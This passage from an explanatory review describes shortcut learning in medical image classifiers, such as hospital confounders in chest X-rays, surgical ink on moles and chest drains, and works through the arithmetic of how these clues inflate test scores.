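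In medical imaging, even the ordinary scores are only roughly equal. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected figures from studies that had trained the same network repeatedly on medical scans. The standard deviation of scores across seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. They then added one point of seed variation to Christodoulou and colleagues' calculation of how often a claimed lead is false. With this variation included, a one-point lead was likely to be false however large the test set was, and a lead had to exceed about three points to be credible. More test images give a more precise score for the networks already trained, but they do not show how much another seed would change it. Sanchez and colleagues caution that their figures come from datasets with only a few hundred scans, and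 they expect less variation in larger ones.

### When the shortcut improves the score

A different problem arises when the unintended feature makes the classifier more accurate on the test distribution. Suppose the lesion is clear on 920 of the 1,000 X-rays and too faint to judge on the other 80. A rule that uses only the lesion, is always right on the clear images and guesses on the faint ones makes about 40 errors and scores about 96%. A rule that uses the lesion where it is clear and the token where it is faint makes about three errors and scores about 99.7%.

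Here the test score does distinguish the rules, but the one that depends partly on the token scores higher. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because aiming for a high i.i.d. score conflicts with the behaviour people want. They separate it from underspecification, in which a classifier with the wanted behaviour could score just as well, but nothing in the procedure selects it.

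If many rules get the same test score, training with different random seeds may produce classifiers that behave differently, and developers can add a requirement, such as ignoring the token, without lowering the score. If using the token improves the score, every good classifier is likely to use it, so comparing classifiers trained with different seeds will reveal little. Making the classifier ignore the token will also lower test accuracy, by 3.7 points in this example.

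The harm from keeping the token depends on where the classifier is used next. At the clinic where the token appears on half the images of each class, the combined rule's score falls to 96%, no worse than the lesion rule's. If the association reversed, the score would fall to about 92%.

### Why training often finds the shortcut first

When several rules fit the data equally well, the training procedure determines which one the network learns, and it often favours the simplest. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues made images by joining two small pictures, either a handwritten 0 and a car or a handwritten 1 and a truck. Either half was enough to give the right label. They trained a variety of networks, and all of them relied entirely on the digit, so replacing the vehicle did not change their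 answers. The result was the same with larger networks and with several standard methods for making networks more robust.

The arithmetic of training explains part of this. Most classifiers output a probability, and training adjusts the network in proportion to the gap between that probability and the label. Suppose the training set has the same make-up as the 1,000 X-rays above, and the network starts by giving every image a probability of 0.5. Each image then has a gap of 0.5, and learning to detect the lesion would help to close all of them, so the total pressure towards the lesion is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Now suppose the network learns the token first. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.96 on 960 images and 0.04 on the other 40. The pressure towards the lesion has dropped to:

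$$960 \times 0.04 + 40 \times 0.96 = 76.8$$

That is about 15% of what it was, and half of it comes from the 40 images where the token indicates the wrong class. If the token always matched the class, there would be no such images, and the pressure would shrink towards zero as the network became more confident.

Researchers call a related effect gradient starvation, after the gradient, which is the quantity that directs each adjustment in training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) explains that the original proof is about the end of training. The proof shows that the stronger one feature is, the less the finished network responds to another, but it does not follow the gradients as they shrink.

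This doesn't explain why the network would learn the token first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily the network can learn it. In the datasets it examines, shortcuts predict the label less well than the intended features but are more available, and networks learn them faster. Researchers disagree about why. Many attribute it to the step-by-step process of training, but *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in which networks with random, untrained values were already biased toward simple functions, which suggests that the cause is the network's design.

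A network does not always keep the rule it learns first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits, where the colour was the shortcut and the digit was what the networks should have learned. The networks learned the colour early, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour. Using fewer images for each adjustment weakened that reliance, because small batches make the adjustments more erratic. Their theory of why this happens assumes that separate parts of the network handle the colour and the digit, which may not hold for real medical images.

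The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts: the rule itself, and the corrections needed where the rule predicts the labels badly. If *L(p)* is the length of rule *p* in bits, *D(p)* the average number of extra bits per image that its imperfect predictions cost, and *N* the number of images, training should favour the rule with the lowest total:

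$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per image, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1. The intended rule is 900 bits longer but saves 0.2 bits per image, so it needs fewer bits in total beyond 900/0.2 = 4,500 images. If both rules predicted the labels equally well, as the token and lesion rules do, there would be no saving per image, and the simpler rule would need fewer bits in total however much data the developers collected.

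More data can also lead a network away from the intended rule. Marty and colleagues consider a complicated but unreliable clue that predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does. With little data, the clue's better predictions don't make up for its longer description, so a network should learn the intended rule. With enough data, they do, and the network should learn the clue instead. The researchers tested both predictions on coloured digits with small watermarks along one edge. The colour was a simple clue, and the watermarks were a complicated one because there were many patterns to learn. The amounts of data at which real networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted amounts. Clues in real images rarely separate so neatly, and Marty and colleagues expect networks to blend partly useful features instead of switching between them.

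Given these results, Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut could explain its score. They adapt this from a rule in animal psychology against attributing an animal's behaviour to reasoning when a simpler process could explain it. Their recommendation puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, but it does not establish that a particular network has learned a shortcut.

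### Looking for the other rules

Training a network with several seeds may give a poor idea of how many rules fit the data, because all the seeds may lead to the same simple one. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, developed a method that forces the networks apart. They train several networks together on the same data and calculate, for each image, how a small change in every pixel would alter each network's output. This list of sensitivities is the input gradient, written ∇<sub>x</sub>*f*. For every pair of networks, they add a penalty to the training objective:

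$$\cos^2\left(\nabla_x f_1(x), \nabla_x f_2(x)\right)$$

The penalty is 1 when two networks respond to the same pattern of changes and 0 when their patterns have nothing in common. Used alone, it produced networks that each depended on a few isolated pixels, which kept the penalty low but had little to do with the content of the pictures. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for sensitivity to changes unlike those found in natural images.

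They tried the method on collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. During training, all four pictures matched the label. In each of four test sets, only one picture still matched it, so accuracy on that set showed whether a network depended on that picture. The table gives the best accuracy among eight networks for each method. The last column gives the accuracy after training on data in which only the picture being tested matched the label.

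| Informative picture | Ordinary training | Method of Teney and colleagues | Trained on that picture's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Ordinary training found only the digit, while the new method found usable rules for all four pictures. But the last column shows that these small networks could barely learn to tell cars from trucks, so for them the digit was the more accurate clue as well as the simpler one.

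Teney and colleagues also applied the method to Camelyon17, a set of tissue-slide images in which a classifier must find tumours. The test images come from hospitals that supplied no training data. Ordinary training reached 68.4% on them, and the new method reached 82.5%. Both methods used the same fixed features, which an existing network had extracted from the images. The features therefore contained information useful at the new hospitals that ordinary training had not used.

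Reaching 82.5% requires picking the best of the networks, which Teney and colleagues did by checking the networks' answers on images from the new hospitals. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals would not have identified the best network, because it did not correlate with accuracy at the new ones. Labels for 1% of the new images, fewer than 1,000, would have been nearly enough to rank the networks correctly. So the method can produce networks that ordinary training misses, but choosing among them takes information that the original test set does not contain.

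### When the design of a network helps

However, a network's design and training make some of the rules that fit the data much easier to learn than others. Researchers call this the network's inductive bias. A high test score is better evidence that the network has learned the intended rule if we also know that its bias favours that rule.

In the stars and moons example, the network that learned position was fully connected. Every pixel had its own adjustable link to the next layer, so the network could easily treat the corners differently. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it responds to a shape in much the same way wherever the shape appears. Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have blocked the shortcut.

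It worked because the designers could name a property that should not matter and could build a network that had difficulty using it. The same approach suits rotation, if turning an image never changes the right answer. It does not suit the metal token, which is a small local pattern that convolutional filters detect well. Convolutional networks also tend to rely on surface texture, and Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. But a preference for shape is not always better, because colour or texture may be the right feature to use for traffic signs or for outlining structures in medical images, as Teney and colleagues point out. Whether a bias helps therefore depends on the task, and somebody has to know the task well enough to choose the bias.

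A general preference for simple rules helps when the intended rule is simpler than the alternatives. In the experiments of Marty and colleagues, it kept networks from relying on the watermarks as long as the training set was not too large. They also suggest that earlier training on varied images can make the intended rule easier to learn, because the network already has some of the features the rule depends on. When the shortcut is the simpler rule, as with the token, the same preference favors the shortcut.

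Training with several seeds can partly check whether the bias determines which rule a network learns. The fifty ImageNet networks shared a design, a dataset and a training procedure but behaved differently on degraded images, so their shared bias had not determined their behaviour on those images. Similar behaviour across seeds is harder to interpret, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained agreed with one another, but they all ignored the vehicles.

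## How can a classifier seem to detect disease by recognising the hospital?

Technicians often mark left or right on a chest X-ray by placing a metal token, like the one in the invented table, on the patient near the corner of the picture. This practice varies between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that a network could use the tokens, and much else in the picture, to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. If one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, a network can use the hospital to predict the label. Statisticians call the hospital a confounder in this case, because it is associated with both the image and the label and so links them without being the disease.

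### Three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset ChestX-ray14, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of Indiana hospitals. Pneumonia was the label on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

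Some of that gap came from differences between the patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels probably added to the gap, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

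The team trained the same kind of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They tested each network on new patients from the hospitals that had supplied its training data (the internal test) and at least once on patients from other hospitals (an external test).

| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC | Drop larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | Yes |
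| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 (Indiana) | No |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 (Indiana) | No |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) | Yes |

The internal score was clearly higher in three of the five comparisons. The other two are weak evidence that the networks performed as well on external data, since Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The AUCs there have a margin of error of seven or eight points either way, so a real drop of five points could easily go unnoticed.

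The network trained on data from both hospitals had the highest score, 0.931, when tested on a mixture of the two hospitals' test patients. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone, close to what the single-hospital networks achieved on their own patients. So the extra training data had hardly changed how well the network separated ill from healthy patients within either hospital, even though its score on the mixture was almost 0.13 above its Mount Sinai score.

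### What the hospital alone is worth

The published counts show where those points could have come from. A program could ignore the picture and give every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher number than every NIH X-ray.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |
| Total | 15,868 | 138,648 |

The program's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia, with ties counting as half. The pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai with probability 14,515/15,868, or 0.915, and the other case comes from NIH with probability 110,767/138,648, or 0.799. Both happen in 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% of pairs, and the program ranks all of these correctly. In another 18.4% of pairs both cases come from Mount Sinai, and in 6.8% both come from NIH. These pairs are ties because the program gives every case from the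 same hospital the same number. It ranks only the remaining 1.7% of pairs incorrectly.

$$\text{AUC} = 0.731 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.184 + 0.068) = 0.857$$

Zech and colleagues ran such a program on their test patients, a slightly different mix, and it scored 0.861. Although the program never uses the image, it did better than either single-hospital network did on its own patients.

The same breakdown also accounts for the 0.931. Suppose a program puts all Mount Sinai X-rays above all NIH ones, but within each hospital ranks patients as well as the pooled network did:

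$$0.731 + 0.184 \times 0.805 + 0.068 \times 0.733 = 0.929$$

Sorting by hospital, plus a moderate ability to find pneumonia within each one, is therefore enough to produce almost exactly the reported score.

The network did not necessarily work this way. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, so a network that relied only on the lungs might also have ranked them higher. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images had no chance to learn that NIH had less pneumonia, but it still reached 0.862 on the mixed test. By the arithmetic above, it correctly ordered about 89% of the pairs from different hospitals, compared with about 98% for the pooled network. Some of the sorting by hospital therefore occurs even when a network cannot learn the difference in prevalence.

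Pooling did not obviously make the network worse. The pooled network scored 0.815 at Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the single-hospital networks, but with 39 cases that lead may be luck. The clearer problem was the internal score of 0.931, which a buyer in Indiana would have wrongly expected the network to match there.

### Changing only the prevalence

To test whether the networks were using the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each of the two large hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. The second column below shows the AUC of a program that ranks patients by hospital alone, calculated from the make-up of each set.

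| Pneumonia at NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal at the hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. As the difference in prevalence grew, its internal score rose by up to 16 points, but its score in Indiana did not rise.

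This is much stronger evidence than the original comparison, because the internal score rose whichever hospital had the extra cases. If the network had only been responding to how ill Mount Sinai's patients looked, moving the pneumonia cases to NIH should have lowered the score. The rise was larger when Mount Sinai had more pneumonia, so the patients' condition may also have contributed. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the rise in the internal scores, because the margins of error there are about nine or ten points either way.

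Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for the same effect in four public collections of chest X-rays, three American and one Spanish. They trained networks on one collection, then on that collection plus a second, and tested both versions on patients from the two hospitals. They reported worst-group accuracy instead of an average. To find it, they measured accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients at each hospital and took the lowest of the four results. This figure is low whenever a network misses most of the ill patients at one hospital, even if its average accuracy is high.

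Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and findings (43%), even though half of the groups in the test came from the added hospital. When Compton and colleagues kept the size of the training set constant, the share was 51%. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the other, and fell for everyone else. A classifier could get the first group right by knowing only the hospital. A network that had become better at recognising the disease should not have lost accuracy on either group.

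The effect depended on the disease. Extra data almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart but often worsened detection of pneumonia, even though the prevalence of both differed widely between the hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to detect, so a network has less to gain from recognising the hospital. This fits the earlier account of training, in which whatever the network learns first reduces the pressure to learn anything else.

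One remedy is to discard images until the disease is equally common at each hospital, as in the middle row of the table. Compton and colleagues found that this often helped, but sometimes training on the balanced data gave a lower worst-group accuracy than training on one hospital's data alone or on both hospitals' unbalanced data.

### How an X-ray gives away its source

A network can use the hospital as a clue only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, more than 99.9% of each. For Indiana, which had far fewer training images, it was right on 737 of 771, or about 96%.

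The metal tokens made the hospital easy to identify, but the network did not need them. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and checked how strongly each one indicated NIH. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough alone to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the corners would therefore not have hidden the hospital.

Using data from one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. In a test on 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each was taken on an inpatient ward or in the emergency department. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were also stored with light and dark reversed, and carried distinctive lettering. The researchers noticed these differences only afterwards, when they inspected the images by eye.

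Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so a classifier could also have used the department as a shortcut, but it would have gained little. About 93% of these X-rays came from the wards, and by the same calculation as before, ranking patients by department alone gives an AUC of only 0.51. A classifier could recognise both the hospital and the department almost perfectly, but only the hospital was much use for predicting pneumonia. A department with its own scanner and a very different mix of patients, such as an intensive care unit, could be a more useful shortcut.

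*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) tested whether a network could still tell which of four public collections an X-ray came from after the obvious clues were removed. The study took 100,000 X-rays from each collection, converted them to the same file format and size, cropped them to the lungs and put black patches over the top corners. A network still identified the right collection about 99% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was still about 99% when everything except the heart, the lungs and the tissue between them was blacked out, and about 89% when only thin white outlines of the organs were left.

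The last result is hard to interpret because the outlines might reflect differences in who the patients were, how they stood, or what mistakes the program that drew the outlines made on each collection. Texture and brightness inside the organs can't explain the result, since the outlines contain neither.

### Contrast and sharpness

In whole images, brightness probably explains much of how a classifier recognises the hospital. An X-ray machine measures how much radiation gets through each point of the body, and software turns the measurements into shades of grey. One manufacturer's software may make bones whiter and lungs darker than another's (a difference in contrast), or make the change from light to dark at the edge of a rib more abrupt (a difference in sharpness). Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, list several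 other causes, including the age of the equipment, its components and the settings technicians choose. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, note that curators of public collections shrink images and adjust their contrast in different ways before release. Rafferty and Rajan's own network also identified the source of an X-ray almost perfectly.

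Unlike a token, these differences run through the whole picture, so cropping can't remove them. They are also hard to remove by adjusting the image, because signs of disease appear as the same kinds of differences. Evening out every difference in contrast, for example, could make the pale patches of pneumonia harder to see.

Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a way to detect such differences before anyone trains a disease classifier. They took 46,894 X-rays labelled as normal from one Boston hospital and divided them at random into two classes. Then they altered the contrast of every image in one class and trained a network to tell the classes apart. Since no image showed disease and the division was random, contrast was the only useful difference. They trained a second kind of network in the same way, altering sharpness instead of contrast.

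Zhang and colleagues then checked their "shortcut detectives" in two ways. They first used COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a hospital system that had collected its positive and negative cases at the same hospitals over the same months. Contrast and sharpness should not have differed between the two groups, and the detectives' AUCs were close to guessing, at 0.47 to 0.56. The researchers then deliberately altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, and the AUC rose to 1.00.

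On COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the sharpness detective reached an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81. Neither had been trained on images labelled for COVID-19, so the positive and negative images must have differed in how they were made or processed. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the detectives' AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its internal test but 0.57 to 0.61 on those three collections.

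A classifier trained to identify the hospital tests only for that shortcut, so a score near 0.5 does not rule out others in the dataset. A high score shows that the shortcut is available, but only further evidence, such as a collapse in performance on outside data, would suggest that a disease classifier used it.

A classifier can identify where a brain scan was taken even when the image retains very little anatomy. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank brain MRI scans from six centres to a block of 12 × 12 × 12 points, or 1,728 numbers per person. A simple classifier working directly on those numbers identified the centre with about 96% accuracy, counting each centre equally. From the same numbers, it predicted a person's sex correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

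Rahbar also passed full scans through a large network whose weights were still random, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from its output as accurately as from the output of trained networks. The centre is therefore a highly available feature, since a network's output can contain it without any training. Differences between the people at each centre explain little of this. When Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the networks' outputs, the score for identifying the centre kept at least about 95% of its value. However, the scans had not been aligned to a common position, so the way each centre framed the head may have helped.

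### Machines of the same model

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested whether a hospital group could avoid bias from scanner differences by buying the same scanner model for every site. They used photoacoustic imaging, a fairly new technique that sends pulses of laser light into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light.

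They examined four devices of one model from one manufacturer and found that each left its own traces. One produced streaks, caused by broken sensors, and ring-shaped noise. In another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The devices also differed in laser energy and in the membrane that touches the skin.

Bender and colleagues then used images of the calves of 295 people at one German hospital, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The images came from two of the four devices. The team corrected the faulty sensors, reduced the noise and aligned the depth of the skin, which made the images from the two devices look much more alike. A network could still tell the two devices' images apart with an AUC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 from a patch of tissue three millimetres square using several wavelengths of light, and 0.74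 using only one.

Next the team trained networks to detect the disease, and varied how strongly the device correlated with the diagnosis by choosing which patients to include. They measured this with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the device and the diagnosis are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. If half the patients are ill and each device imaged half the patients, a phi of 0.5 or −0.5 means that 75% of one device's patients are ill and 25% of the other's.

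A network trained on data with that strength of association did well on test patients who had the same association or a stronger one. Its AUC fell steadily as the association in the test data weakened and then changed direction. It also tended to classify patients from the first device as ill and those from the second as healthy. A network trained with no association between device and disease performed about equally on all the test sets. Bias was already measurable at a phi of 0.25, which under the same assumptions means 62.5% against 37.5%, a gap that could easily arise when two clinics pool their patients. At a phi of 1 or −1, the networks' outputs depended entirely on the device.

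Bender and colleagues distinguish a confounder's detectability (how easily a network can recognise it) from its utility (how much it helps to predict the label). Their corrections barely changed detectability, but balancing the patients removed the confounder's utility, which was enough to make the classifier treat both devices alike. The early layers of the balanced network still carried information about the device, but this seemed to have little effect on its answers. So even if the device can be identified from a network's internal values, the network's diagnosis may not depend on it.

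Balancing worked better here than it did for Compton and colleagues, but the setting was simpler, with one disease, one hospital and two devices. The shortcut also had an unusual advantage, because the disease was hard to detect (an AUC of about 0.77) and the device was trivial to identify. Where the disease is more obvious, a weak association with the device may do less harm. The two devices were also different versions of the same model, so some of the differences between them may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

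### Beer, beans and knees

In all these studies, the classifiers were trained to detect a disease that the images might really show. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling instead trained networks to predict from knee X-rays who avoided beer and who avoided refried beans, which the X-rays should not reveal. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease that had also asked its participants about their diet. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that there were more than 25,000 X-rays.

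The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Both scores are modest but well above guessing, and the beer score is about the same as the 0.733 that Zech and colleagues' pooled network achieved for pneumonia among NIH patients.

The networks probably predicted diet from other personal information that the X-rays reveal. ZME Science reports that the researchers' networks could identify the clinic with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%. They could also identify the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the year of the image. Drinking habits differ between men and women and between cities, so a network that responds to sex and clinic can predict beer drinking even if beer has no visible effect on the knee. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be 'double-edged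 sword' in medical research* (2024) gives this explanation for both foods and adds that the scanner also helps identify the city.

Hill and colleagues caution, in a quote published by Health Imaging, that a network that can learn to recognise a variable does not necessarily do so when trained for another task. They tried to remove some of the clues, with little success. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill says that a network prevented from using one clue would learn another that it had previously ignored. This makes it difficult to tell how much each clue contributed, and more difficult to prove that none is left.

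The association between the X-rays and beer drinking was still real among the people in the study, and it was strong enough for the network to do better than guessing, but it had nothing to do with what beer does to a knee. The same network might fail in a city with different habits. It would also be useless for finding out whether beer damages joints, although someone might think otherwise because of its score.

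Common sense makes us doubt predictions about beer and beans from X-rays, but it would not make us doubt a more plausible target. In an earlier study of the same X-rays, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinic with over 95% accuracy and found that the clinics differed significantly in both their patients and their patients' outcomes. A network could therefore predict a patient's outcome partly by recognising the clinic. If it did so with an AUC of 0.73, the result could pass for a medical discovery, and the score alone would not distinguish this network from the one that predicted beer drinking.

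## How can a classifier read medical decisions or related conditions instead of the disease?

A classifier can learn a misleading clue even when all its images come from one hospital and one scanner. Before a patient is imaged, a doctor has often examined them and formed a suspicion, and has sometimes begun treatment. This can leave traces in the image, such as ink on the skin or a tube in the chest. The traces are more common in images with a positive label, because doctors mark or treat patients they think are ill. A network can learn to use these traces, and its answer then partly reflects what a doctor already believed.

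Collecting images from more hospitals may not help. It can weaken the link between a disease and one hospital's scanner, because other hospitals have other scanners. But doctors everywhere put tubes into the chests of people with collapsed lungs, so each new hospital adds more images that show the tube and the collapsed lung together.

### Ink beside a mole

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested how the ink affects a classifier. The classifier was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin growths. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, which are dangerous skin cancers, with and without ink. They also cropped the photographs to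 remove the ink.

| Photographs | Melanomas caught (of 23) | False alarms (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The moles were the same each time, so differences between patients cannot explain the rise from 17 false alarms to 58. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training photographs. The experiment shows that the ink affected the classifier's answers, but this explanation of why is an inference about the training data.

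The AUC fell by less than five points while the false alarms more than tripled. Ink raised the classifier's estimated probability of melanoma for harmless moles, which pushed many of them over the alarm threshold. But the AUC depends only on ranking, and most melanomas still ranked above most harmless moles, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have missed most of the harm.

Cropping gave even fewer false alarms than using photographs without ink. Something else in the surrounding skin may also have caused false alarms, or the closer view may have helped, so the effect of the ink alone is best judged by comparing the first two rows.

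The ink gives a classifier a clue only if surgeons mark some kinds of growth more often than others. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a dataset in which every growth was a melanoma that needed removal, so ink could not separate melanomas from harmless moles. It still mentions a theoretical risk that surgeons had outlined the thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often.

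Winkler and colleagues' classifier caught 22 of the 23 melanomas even without ink. The main harm from the ink was false alarms, which could lead to unnecessary operations. Other traces of medical care can cause a classifier to miss the disease.

### A tube in the chest

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. On an X-ray the drain is usually much easier to see than the thin line that marks the edge of the collapsed lung.

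*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% of the time when there was not.

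Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification: one label covers several groups of patients that nobody has recorded separately, and the largest group dominates the average. Suppose a network ranks treated and untreated cases against the same people without a pneumothorax. Its overall AUC is then the average for the two groups, weighted by their size. If it had an AUC of 0.94 for the treated cases but could only guess on the untreated ones, the overall figure would still look respectable:

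$$0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.852$$

(With the reported 0.77 in place of 0.5, the sum gives 0.91 rather than 0.87, so the published figures probably did not use exactly the same comparison patients for both groups.)

A program that checks new X-rays is most valuable when it finds a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) that nobody has noticed, because an untreated one can kill. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and are usually out of danger. The relevant score for this use is therefore 0.77, the score for cases without a drain. The test set contained few of these cases, perhaps because people with drains have repeated X-rays to check on their recovery.

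Untreated cases may be harder to see, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network used the drain. If doctors leave the smallest collapses to heal without a drain, the untreated group would contain more of the difficult cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar gap in a network that detected hip fractures at the Royal Adelaide Hospital. It caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, a difference that can be explained without a shortcut.

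A fairer comparison uses pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs) of similar size. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, using 4,758 chest X-rays from a public collection, half of which showed a pneumothorax. They used the collection's outlines of the trapped air to select the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, which included 457 cases with a chest tube and 138 without. They then trained a simple classifier on the output of each of eight networks that had already learned general features from large image collections.

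The best of these classifiers had a sensitivity of 96.7% on the small cases with a tube, but none did better than guessing on the small cases without one. Further training of the networks themselves helped somewhat, and two reached 72.0% and 58.6% on the cases without a tube.

Li and colleagues also trained networks to outline the trapped air, and scored the overlap with existing outlines from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). On the small cases, the best network scored 0.308 without a tube and 0.248 with one. The air was no easier to locate when a tube was present, so the high sensitivity probably did not come from clearer signs of disease.

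The tube cannot explain the networks' whole score, though. It appeared in 1,753 of the 2,379 X-rays with a pneumothorax (73.7%) and was absent from 2,113 of the 2,379 without one (88.8%). A rule that looked only for the tube would have an AUC of:

$$\frac{0.737 + 0.888}{2} = 0.81$$

The eight simple classifiers had AUCs between 0.870 and 0.964 over all sizes of pneumothorax, so they must also have used other information, probably including the collapsed lung itself.

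*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites work that found the same difference between patients with and without drains in CheXpert, the Stanford collection. CheXpert does not record drains, so measuring the difference there takes extra work. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a separate network to detect drains, starting from a small set of images that other researchers had labelled. The network had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, so the study kept only the X-rays on which it was most confident.

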